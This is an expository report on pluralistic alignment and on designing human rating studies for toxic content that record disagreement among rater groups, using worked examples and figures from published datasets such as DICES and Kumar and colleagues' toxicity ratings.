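An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would give all the reasonable answers, explaining why some readers see a remark about demographics and others see contempt for old people. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They also let developers add limits such as safety. If the window is too wide, the chatbot presents a fringe view as an equal side in a debate.

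A steerable chatbot would answer faithfully from a perspective the user specifies, such as that of a charity for older people. Someone still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "older people" encourages stereotyped answers.

A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as a condition on probabilities, given here in words:

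P(model gives the answer | question, group) ≈ P(person gives the answer | question, group)

If 60% of the population finds a comment offensive, a chatbot should call it offensive in about 60% of its replies. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a user who asks only once gets one answer and no hint that other answers exist.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that none of these aims is complete until the developer names the people whose views define success, and that a correct overall share can hide large errors. Suppose a population has equal numbers of older and younger people, and 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger people call the comment toxic. A model that reversed the two figures would still get the overall share of 50% right, but it would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 both pursued one of the three forms and compared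 the model with an actual population or group.

The distributional form suits a label better than it suits a platform's actions. A soft label that matches a group's votes meets the definition, but so would a filter that hid six of every ten copies of the joke at random, and that filter would anger users. Sorensen and colleagues agree that such randomness is unwelcome where a system's behavior needs tight control. A platform can store the full spread of opinion in its labels and still apply one rule to everyone.

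Varied answers may also fall short of pluralism. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism is mainly about keeping real conflicts of value visible while people deliberate. A chatbot that agreed with each user about the boomer joke would give varied answers, but no user would learn from it that people disagree about the joke.

### The case for representing disagreement

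People targeted by abuse often know things about it that others don't. Fleisig and colleagues observe that some raters know more about a comment than others, that some are more affected by a model's decision, and that a majority vote ignores both differences. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) cites research by Larimore and colleagues in which white raters were much worse than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. Calling one group worse presupposes a standard for what counts as racism, so the finding can't settle a dispute about that standard. The finding is more persuasive for comments that rely on a code or stereotype outsiders don't know.

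Another argument starts from the power of large platforms and chatbots, which apply one set of rules to people who disagree about what is harmful. Public reason is the idea in political philosophy that a government may coerce its citizens only on principles that all of them could reasonably accept. A company isn't a government, and leaving a small forum is much easier than leaving a country, but the comparison is stronger for services that are harder to avoid.

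The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov apply a similar test to AI. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary from their research group, MINT, they find that on reasonably contested moral questions, crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI all lack both political legitimacy and sufficient grounds for thinking the answers correct. This supports building a fairer procedure than either crowds or AI labels have provided, rather than keeping the old crowd of raters.

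The perspectivist argument that disagreement among raters is useful information needs the fewest moral assumptions. A platform that knows the boomer comment divides readers 60 to 40 can expect complaints whichever way it decides, and can have a person review similar comments. Röttger and colleagues suggest comparing a model's decisions with the full spread of ratings to estimate how acceptable users would find them.

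These arguments lead to different panels. If the label should reflect experience of abuse, the builder should recruit extra raters from the targeted group, because a proportional sample would let everyone else outvote a small minority on comments about that minority. A panel chosen for legitimacy should instead resemble the whole public. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labeling and ask builders to choose openly where on it to work, since defaulting to a majority vote is also a choice.

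### Objections and replies

Rules have to be uniform and predictable because people need to know in advance what they may post, and a moderator must either apply a rule or not. This is a good reason not to let disagreement decide outcomes case by case, but the disagreement can still be recorded. Courts with several judges, for example, often publish dissenting opinions alongside a judgment that binds everyone.

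A uniform rule doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who turn to considerations such as justice and policy when statutes and precedents don't settle a case. This raises the question of whose values guide the decision. Keeping a record of disagreement takes deliberate effort. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that systems built for scale and consistency tend to smooth over differences in judgment unless an institution commits to preserving them.

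Cercas Curry and colleagues raise a different worry, that some disagreement is simply prejudice. They call a statement hateful if it contains a stereotype or attack that the surrounding culture's norms identify as such, and they define offence as how an individual feels about it. A joke about women drivers can therefore be hateful even if a man who hears it isn't offended. They recommend labeling hate and offence separately and recruiting raters with relevant experience.

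Cercas Curry and colleagues are right that an opinion doesn't become sound because a rater holds it, and some raters' judgments do follow their prejudices. But they concede that norms are fuzzy at the borders, and that finding raters with the right experience for every item is probably impossible. Careful readers can disagree about whether the boomer comment even uses a stereotype of old people. Dismissing some answers as prejudiced before collecting them would assume the conclusion. It is better to keep the separate ratings, so that someone can find the experienced minority the researchers want builders to listen to, and explain any decision to give other raters less weight.

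How common a judgment is doesn't justify it, so a joke isn't harmful just because sixty percent of raters say it is. Spizzirri bases this point on David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be done, and *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* concludes that combining people's views cannot bypass deep moral commitments. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model matching a population's views will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

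This is correct as a warning against inferring moral truth from a poll. It applies equally to the alternatives, since a majority vote is also a poll and an AI label records what a model produced. A stored distribution at least doesn't present the count as a verdict. When raters hold authority, their vote decides what to do, as an election does. It isn't meant to prove anything, so it should be judged by whether the procedure was fair.

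Bai and colleagues also object that written principles are easier to inspect than human labels, and Röttger and colleagues make the same point in favor of prescriptive guidelines. But a written rule is open to inspection whether people or an AI apply it. Written rules can also leave conflicts unresolved, as Spizzirri says of "Be helpful and harmless." *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label rests on, which would make a human or AI label easier to check. The objection is a good reason for a platform to publish its policy, but little reason to stop asking people what they think of the results.

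The most awkward objection for critics of AI labels is that the crowds of human raters never represented the public. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young, and that a few prolific raters can supply much of a dataset. By Coyne's conditions, such a crowd has no authority. Replacing it with a model therefore removes a flawed source of evidence, not a democratic arrangement. The usual remedy for a poor sample is a better one, which is also needed to check AI labels against the public's judgment.

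The objections refute the claims that every rating deserves equal weight and that a system should mirror its raters. But the case for recording disagreement still holds wherever no accepted rule or fact settles the question. How often that happens depends on the content, as three examples show.

### A threat, a slur and a political insult

Suppose a private message reads, "I know where you park. You won't make it home tonight." The platform's rule forbids threats of violence, and hardly anyone objects to it. Jiang and colleagues (2021), cited by Röttger and colleagues, found that people in all eight countries they surveyed considered support for mass murder very harmful, though they differed widely over sexually explicit language. Labeling should be prescriptive here, with raters applying the designers' judgment. If raters disagree, they are most likely missing context, since the sender and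 recipient might be joking about a video game. Showing raters the rest of the conversation will help more than recruiting a broader panel. Little is lost by using an AI label in this case, as long as the designers check it on difficult examples.

People sometimes reclaim slurs, as when a gay man greets a friend online with an anti-gay slur that both of them use affectionately. A rule that bans the word is clear, but it would mislabel this greeting. Cercas Curry and colleagues make a similar point about gendered slurs, which may be out of place in a public debate but acceptable in academic work on swearing.

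The builder needs evidence about how the people concerned would take the greeting, so it makes sense to recruit gay raters and ask whether others in their community would find it hostile. It also makes sense to record the share who gave each answer, since the raters may well disagree. An AI label based on how readers in general react to the word would lose this information. Once the platform has the evidence, it can write an exception into its policy and have a model apply it to clear cases, though the model's input often won't show who is speaking.

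The political insult "Anyone who still votes for them is a brain-dead parasite" is a harder case. It contains no coded language that raters would need explained, and a survey would probably show that the party's supporters and opponents see it differently. Recruiting the targets as raters doesn't solve the problem here, because if a party's voters had the final say on insults to themselves, every party could veto harsh criticism.

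The platform needs to decide how much abuse of voters to allow. Coyne assigns political controversies to raters with authority, which here would mean a representative panel drawn from all parties. The panel could set the rule, and people or a model could then apply it prescriptively. If the platform skips the panel and has a model label insults as "toxic" without defining the word, the model's developer sets the rule by default. A small gardening forum can reasonably ban political insults because its owner dislikes them, but an owner's dislike is a much weaker reason on a platform where a large part of a country argues about politics.

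The boomer comment is partly about an age group and partly about voting, so rating it takes two questions. Older raters are well placed to judge whether it expresses contempt for old people. Readers of every age should help decide whether the site allows jokes about a generation's votes. Both answers would be hard to recover from a single "toxic" label.

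## Collecting ratings that can show disagreement

Before a platform hands its labeling to a model, it needs a human reference sample to check the AI labels against. This is a set of items rated by many people whose backgrounds are known. A few hundred items can be enough, because the platform doesn't have to train a filter on them. The hard part is finding enough raters from each group whose view matters.

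### How many raters per item

Suppose 20% of a site's readers are over 65, and most of them hear contempt in the boomer comment that younger readers miss. A rater picked at random has an 80% chance of being younger, so the chance that a panel of five includes nobody over 65 is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If 20% of the rater pool is over 65, a randomly drawn panel of three has a 51% chance of including no one from that age group, and a panel of five has a 33% chance. Another 41% of five-person panels include exactly one older rater. If she alone calls the comment toxic, the builder can't tell whether her age group shares her view or she misread the comment. Raters over 65 are the majority in only 6% of five-person panels. Three to five raters therefore can't reliably reveal a minority view, even if the builder stores every rating with the rater's age.

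Real rater pools can be more lopsided than this. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment. Only 3% of the raters were 65 or older. A random panel of five from that pool would include nobody in that age group 86% of the time.

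The researchers chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78% of the comments, the share of raters who found the comment toxic had come within 10% of its final value after five ratings. Stopping at five is a sensible way to save money if the aim is an overall average. But the final value included those first five ratings, so the share was bound to approach it as more ratings came in. The pilot also didn't test whether five people could represent any particular group.

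Five raters per comment can still be enough to show how a group generally rates. The pool included roughly 500 people aged 65 or over, and combining their answers across thousands of comments would show whether they tend to be stricter than younger raters. But it wouldn't show how they divide over the boomer comment, which someone checking that comment's label needs to know.

An estimate of a group's view of a single item is more precise when more of the group's members rate the item. If half of a large group finds a comment toxic, an estimate from n members has a typical sampling error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 22 percentage points with five raters, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

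Recent recommendations for the number of raters per item vary because they serve different purposes. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined how reliably ratings reveal polarization between groups and found little improvement beyond 20 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined the trade-off between more items and more raters per item when the ratings have to support a statistical test. On DICES, Aroyo and colleagues' collection of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. A strict rater tends to be strict about everything, so a hundred answers from one person are weaker evidence than one answer each from a hundred people.

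Twenty raters are a reasonable minimum for noticing a large split. But if they come equally from two groups, each group's share is estimated from only ten people and has a typical error of 16 percentage points. A builder who wants to report each group's share should plan for at least 20 raters per group.

### Recruiting by group

Raters recruited at random from a crowdwork site reflect the makeup of that site. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of comments under cable news videos. In its pilot, 66% of the raters were Democrats and 23% were Republicans. The full study used 20 raters per comment and reserved six places each for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

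Even a very large pool of raters needs such quotas. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 135,556 labels from 8,472 people, but *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of only about 3.5 raters per post. Some groups of raters were too small to yield any statistically significant results.

Quotas also save money. To get 20 raters over 65 for each comment by chance, the site in the example would need about 100 raters per comment. With quotas, it could recruit 20 older and 20 younger people. At the ten cents per rating that Weerasooriya and colleagues paid, rating a sample of 500 comments this way would cost $2,000, plus fees and the cost of finding the older raters.

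The builder then has to undo the quotas when estimating what readers as a whole think. Suppose 16 of the 20 older raters and 8 of the 20 younger ones call the boomer comment toxic. That makes 24 of 40, or 60%. But older people are half of the panel and only a fifth of the readership, so the estimate for all readers is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

An unweighted count would show a majority that doesn't exist among the site's readers. Publishing the two groups' shares with the weighted figure lets others check the calculation or use different weights.

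### Experiences and beliefs

Age and party are easy to recruit by, but they may not be what divides raters. Kumar and colleagues also asked their raters about experiences and attitudes, and estimated how each trait changed the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column of the table converts these changes in odds into percentages of comments rated toxic, assuming 30% for the comparison group.

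| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Share rated toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |
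| Holds the sender most responsible for dealing with toxic content | Holds bystanders most responsible | 0.62 | 21% |

Raters who had been targets of abuse tended to rate comments as more toxic, while those who had witnessed it tended to rate them as less toxic. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathize with other victims, while witnesses grow used to abuse or compare new comments with worse ones. The data can't confirm either explanation. Raters also answered the questions about their experiences after rating the comments, so reading nasty comments could have changed what they remembered or counted as toxic. Asking beforehand is also risky, because raters would then know what the study is about.

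Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on average, but the comments covered every kind of subject, so large differences could have cancelled out. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) separated types of content and did find political differences. In one study, 641 people rated 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five harmless posts in African American English, and five containing ordinary swearing. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people.

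The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established questionnaire about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities. In the study of 641 people, those with higher scores tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.57. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one measure falls at a constant rate as the other rises.) More conservative people also tended to give lower ratings, with correlations of −0.37 for offensiveness and −0.44 for racism. Race mattered less. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white raters.

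For African American English, the shift went the other way but was much weaker. Raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09, but their ratings of offensiveness did not differ significantly. In the study of 571 posts, conservatives rated African American English as both more offensive and more racist, though some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs. The rater's race made no measurable difference in either study. A panel balanced only by race could therefore give very different labels depending on its members' politics.

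Asking about beliefs can be quick. For the larger set of posts, Sap and colleagues used one question from each of their scales. The answers help a builder describe the panel and notice who is missing, but they don't show how a given person will rate a given comment. Demographics don't show this either. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that adding demographics did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings in Kumar and colleagues' data.

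The choice of comments also affects how much disagreement a study finds. Kumar and colleagues found some disagreement among the five raters on 85% of comments, but they had oversampled comments whose Perspective scores suggested that raters would disagree. A platform that wants to know how often its own users disagree should draw part of its reference sample at random from its own content and keep that part separate from comments chosen because they are contested.

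### Crossing age, gender and ethnicity

If a builder sets separate quotas for age and ethnicity, most of the older raters might be white and most of the younger ones Black. A gap between old and young raters would then be impossible to distinguish from a gap between white and Black raters. Crossing the categories, by setting a quota for each combination of age and ethnicity, prevents this.

DICES contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The larger of its two subsets has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India, and is mainly for comparing the two countries. The other 350 conversations use a crossed design, in which every rater judged every conversation. For this subset, Aroyo and colleagues wanted 120 American raters spread equally over 12 combinations of three age groups and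 four ethnic groups.

The collection's total of over 2.5 million ratings counts each answer to the 16 or 24 safety questions that raters went through for every conversation. A single "yes" made the conversation unsafe in that rater's overall judgment. Counting only one overall judgment per rater per conversation gives about 115,000, which is still exceptional for so few conversations.

The balance was hard to achieve. Of the 123 people who rated the 350 conversations, 56 belonged to Generation Z and only 31 to Generation X or older. The researchers then dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. They dropped six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. These numbers are too small to support conclusions about either group, but they show why builders should count the raters in each group after a quality check as well as at sign-up.

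In one of the rated conversations, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers chose the conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical. Even so, a random panel of five raters would have missed the gap or recorded it only as a few differing votes.

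Homan and colleagues also analyzed all the conversations together, using a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter and some conversations being more harmful. Ethnicity and gender mattered in combination, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women, so an average for women or for Asians would have misdescribed them. Indigenous raters also appeared especially sensitive to how severe the harm was, but there were only ten of them.

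A diverse panel doesn't protect minority views if the builder then takes a majority vote. About a third of the individual ratings of the 350 conversations were "unsafe". A safety expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of those the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The separate ratings show which raters agreed with the expert.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the crossed design to 1,000 AI-generated images. Its 637 raters covered all 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each person rated only about 50 images, so an image typically had about one rater from each combination. One young Black woman's rating of an image can't represent the views of all young Black women, but her group's ratings across hundreds of images can show whether its members tend to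 see harm in the same kinds of images.

To test this, the researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. The ratio was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole but 1.39 for its Black members. Combinations of age and gender showed no significant effect. If the budget covers only some combinations, these results support combining ethnicity with age or gender rather than age with gender.

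Rastogi and colleagues then simulated ordinary safety checks by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel usually passed. The researchers had filled this set with images that divided earlier raters. The two panels agreed on most images, but a platform that used only one of them would have had no record of the disagreement over the rest.

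The raters earned $22.50 each for an average of 37 minutes' work. At that rate, the sample of 500 comments with 40 raters each would cost about $9,000 instead of $2,000. That is still a small expense for a platform about to automate millions of decisions.

### Raters from the group a post is about

For a post about a particular group, the builder can compare ratings from members of that group (in-group raters) with ratings from other people (out-group raters). In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, with three in-group and three out-group raters for each post. Each post contained a statement from an existing collection of machine-written text about minorities, and most also included an invented conversation around the statement.

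Raters outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than members of the group did when content targeted Asians, but higher ratings when it targeted Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about these three groups and so overestimate the harm. A platform that relies on outsiders could therefore leave up posts that Asian users find toxic and remove posts that gay users consider harmless.

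The two sides reached different labels on 27.5% of posts. Some of that disagreement would appear even if their views were identical, because each panel had only three people. If 60% of everyone would call a post toxic, two random panels of three would reach different majorities 46% of the time. At 90%, the panels would differ 5% of the time. The differences in direction are more reliable, since they rest on hundreds of posts about each group. A builder could find out how much of the 27.5% reflects group membership by recruiting six in-group raters per post, dividing them at random into two panels, and measuring how often the panels disagree.

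Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group label as the correct one, which makes sense because they asked whether the post would be toxic to the group it targets. That label is less suited to deciding whether a site should remove the post, because removal also affects other users.

### Wording the question

Raters can understand the same word differently. Before their main study, Kumar and colleagues asked three sets of people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". "Hateful" mostly suggested insults and attacks on someone's identity. "Toxic" also suggested threats and comments that were off-topic or unconstructive, and the researchers chose it because it was the broadest. But that breadth also lets raters agree on the label for different reasons. When all five raters agreed that a comment was toxic, they chose identical reasons, such as "insult"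 or "threat", only 0.4% of the time. A builder who needs to know what people object to should ask for the reason along with the rating.

People can also find a comment toxic without wanting it removed. In the same study, 30% of raters would not have removed any comment from the internet, and a tenth of those raters had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". Inferring support for removal from toxicity ratings would therefore overstate it.

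In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English-language comments, and gave half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The definition narrowed the differences between regions but did not remove them.

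These differences are modest, and country and region together explained less than 4% of the variation in ratings. Some of the differences may also come from recruitment, because a quota for each country doesn't ensure that its raters are typical of that country. China had the lowest average of any country, but more than two-thirds of its raters were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than elsewhere.

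Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same ratings, reports that people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. People over 50 also chose it slightly more often than younger people. The option keeps guesses out of the data, but discarding these answers removes a larger share of some groups' ratings, so the builder should report these answers by group.

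Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. A comment could have as few as three raters from each region, so the data show more reliably which kinds of comment divide regions than where a region stands on a single comment.

### One's own view or a guess at others'

A builder who can't recruit older raters might ask younger ones whether the boomer comment would offend older people. Asking about others can change the answers even when the question doesn't name a group. Rastogi and colleagues asked each rater both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" Answers to the second question were higher on average and differed less between groups. The probability that a random Black rater gave a higher score than a random white rater was 57% for personal harm and 53% for harm to others. A builder who asks only about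 "others" will therefore see less disagreement than there is.

Guesses about what offends a specific group can be wrong. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked Democrats, Republicans and independents whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend each of the other two groups, then compared the guesses with those groups' own answers. People predicted each other's offense poorly, and Republicans were the least accurate. For example, Republicans expected independents to be as offended as they were by a comment demanding prison for Donald Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection, but independents were less offended.

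Raters can also agree on a wrong guess. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) found that Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when giving their own. Shared stereotypes could produce that result, so high agreement among raters predicting others' reactions is not evidence that their predictions are right.

Guesses are still useful for finding misunderstandings. If younger raters predict that 20% of older readers will object to the boomer comment and 80% do, the platform learns that younger moderators are likely to underestimate complaints about similar jokes. It can learn this only if it also asks older readers what they think.

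## Separating differences of value from error

If four of ten raters call the boomer comment harmless, one of them may have skimmed it and another may have thought that only threats count as toxic. A dataset that keeps every rating includes these mistakes along with the sincere views. Anyone who later compares the dataset with AI labels will count the mistakes as opinions the model missed. The dataset's builder therefore needs to estimate how much of the disagreement is error.

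What counts as error depends on what raters are asked to do. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what the rater thinks. Its causes include inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions. By this definition, a prejudiced rating isn't noise if the rater means it. The definition suits descriptive labeling, which records raters' own views. When raters apply a platform's rule, a sincere rating can still be wrong because the rater misunderstood the rule.

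### Checking for each source of disagreement

| Source | Example with the boomer comment | Check | What points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater clicks "not toxic" without reading | Attention tests, repeat ratings | The rater misses obvious answers or contradicts earlier ones |
| Unclear instructions | One rater takes "toxic" to mean threatening, another to mean rude | Written reasons | Raters apply different definitions |
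| Ambiguous text | "Won't be around" could mean dead or merely out of politics | Written reasons | Raters describe different meanings |
| Missing context | Raters don't know that the author is 74 and joking about herself | Added context for half of the raters | The split narrows among those who see it |
| Taste | One rater enjoys dark humor and another finds it crude | Repeat ratings, a question about removal | Ratings are stable, but raters wouldn't impose them on others |
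| Values | Raters disagree about how much respect a joke owes old people | Repeat ratings, written reasons, comparison of groups | The split survives the other checks |

Taste and values are hard to tell apart because both produce stable ratings. It helps to ask raters whether the site should remove the comment for everyone, since people don't usually expect strangers to share their sense of humor.

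An attention test is an item whose answer no attentive person could miss. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and some pairs were the same response twice, as a test. For toxicity, the comment "Thanks, that helped" would work. The boomer comment would be a bad test, because the raters who failed it would be those with the less common view.

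The same raters also saw some pairs again, in reverse order, after a long delay. Their second ratings of overall similarity matched their first exactly in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Two different raters came within one point of each other only 78% of the time. Twenty-four repeats is a small sample, but the raters were probably not guessing, since they agreed with themselves more than with each other.

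People don't always agree with their own earlier ratings. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) repeated some ratings of photographs after five months. The correlation between a person's old and new ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people. Some of the disagreement between people would therefore exist even if they all held the same views.

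Repeat ratings also help a builder judge how much of the disagreement between raters could come from slips. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, two ratings by the same person will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If everyone found the boomer comment toxic, these slips would produce a minority of 10%. A builder who sees raters contradict themselves 18% of the time but finds a minority of 40% can conclude that slips don't explain most of the disagreement.

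A rater who consistently misreads the instructions will pass this test, so written reasons are useful. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters labeled 500 items for whether one sentence followed from another, and gave 1,933 reasons for their labels. They then reviewed their own reasons and each other's. This exposed many errors that had looked like legitimate variation, although some variation remained. Raters didn't catch all of their own errors. Of the 153 "neutral" labels that were rejected, 92 were rejected only because the other raters jointly objected.

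That kind of peer review is riskier for toxicity, where colleagues might reject a reason because they hold different values. It is safer to let raters withdraw their own labels and to ask colleagues only whether a reason misstates the comment or the instructions. Reasons can also reveal disagreement behind a shared label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, raters who chose the same label had understood the text differently.

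### Comparing agreement within and across groups

Suppose 30% of the raters in group A and 90% of those in group B call a comment toxic. Two random members of B will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two random members of A 58% of the time. A random member of A and a random member of B will agree only 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Careless clicking would not produce this pattern unless one group were more careless than the other.

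*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the group association index, which Rastogi and colleagues later applied to images. The index divides agreement within a group by agreement between the group and everyone else. On the raw figures above, group B scores 0.82 / 0.34, or about 2.4, though the researchers mainly used measures that adjust for chance and cover a whole set of items. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the category combines people with different views.

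Small groups can score high by chance, so GRASP includes a permutation test. The test shuffles the raters' demographic profiles while leaving their ratings in place, recalculates the index, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled groups score as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, leaving out the 19 raters whom its builders had judged unreliable. Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. White men had the highest index, at 1.26, and chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Only their index remained significant after a correction for testing many groups, and the group had just nine people. Asian women, also nine people, had an index of 0.54. Even among white men, chance-adjusted agreement was only 0.22, so they disagreed a great deal with each other.

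The index can't show why a group differs. If a site recruited all its older raters through an agency that explained the task badly, they would share a misunderstanding and could score well above 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that separating good disagreement from bad needs more work, and they give poor training in one rater pool as an example of the bad kind.

### How much variation a 60-point gap explains

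Groups A and B differ by 60 percentage points, far more than the 34 points between Black and white raters over the chatbot's "lynching tree" reply. Yet most of the variance in their answers is within the groups. Variance measures how mixed answers are. For a yes-or-no question, it is the share of "yes" times the share of "no", which ranges from 0 when everyone agrees to 0.25 for an even split.

- Share of all raters who say "toxic": 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48
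- Total variance: 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496
- Variance between the groups: 0.7 × (0.30 − 0.48)² + 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.48)² = 0.0756
- Variance within the groups: 0.7 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.174

The gap between the groups accounts for 30% of the variance, and the other 70% is disagreement among people in the same group. Most of the disagreement within groups comes from group A, where three in ten raters side with the majority of group B.

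Knowing someone's group is still very useful here. Guessing "not toxic" for everyone would be right 52% of the time, while guessing "toxic" for members of B and "not toxic" for members of A would be right 76% of the time. But guessing by group would be wrong about 30% of A, and a dataset that stored one answer per group would contain the same errors.

Older methods for cleaning ratings assume one true label for everyone, so they treat a minority's sincere answers as errors. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate true label for each group, along with how often each rater departs from it. In simulations with a 20% minority and five ratings per item, the model's estimates of rater reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method.

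This is a clear improvement when groups differ and their members mostly agree. But NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried, a simplification that Ivey and colleagues acknowledge. For the comment above, it would tend to treat the "toxic" ratings from 30% of A as errors. A builder can use the model to flag raters for a closer look, but should keep their original ratings.

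### Why demographics predict individual ratings poorly

Most comments divide groups much less than this invented one. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analyzed ten sets of ratings on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The recorded information about raters, which in some cases included attitudes and habits, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the ratings. Similar information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans reported voting for president in 2012.

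The highest figure, 10.6%, came from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. Differences between the comments explained another 24%, which left 65% unexplained. Hu and Collier suggest that personality, moral beliefs and life experience could account for some of the remainder. Carelessness and passing moods could too, and the analysis can't separate these from lasting differences between people. It also included only additive effects, so it would miss a trait that matters only in combination with another.

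Groups can differ on average even when these figures are low. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of an equally large group call a comment toxic. With 1,000 independent ratings from each, the sampling error of the gap is only about two points, so a researcher would almost certainly detect it. But group membership explains just 1% of the variance in ratings, and knowing a rater's group raises the accuracy of a guess about their rating only from 50% to 55%. Across many comments, a group may also be stricter on some subjects and more lenient on others, which makes membership a weaker predictor overall.

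The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much group membership helps predict a person's ratings by training a model on the ratings of 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' data. The model had a separate component for each rater, to which the researchers added components shared by everyone of the same age group, gender, education or sexual orientation. Using people's real groups did not predict ratings significantly better than using randomly shuffled ones. The test was demanding, however, because the model had already learned from about 22 ratings per person, which may have reflected whatever the person's age or gender would have added. The researchers also used only one trait at a time.

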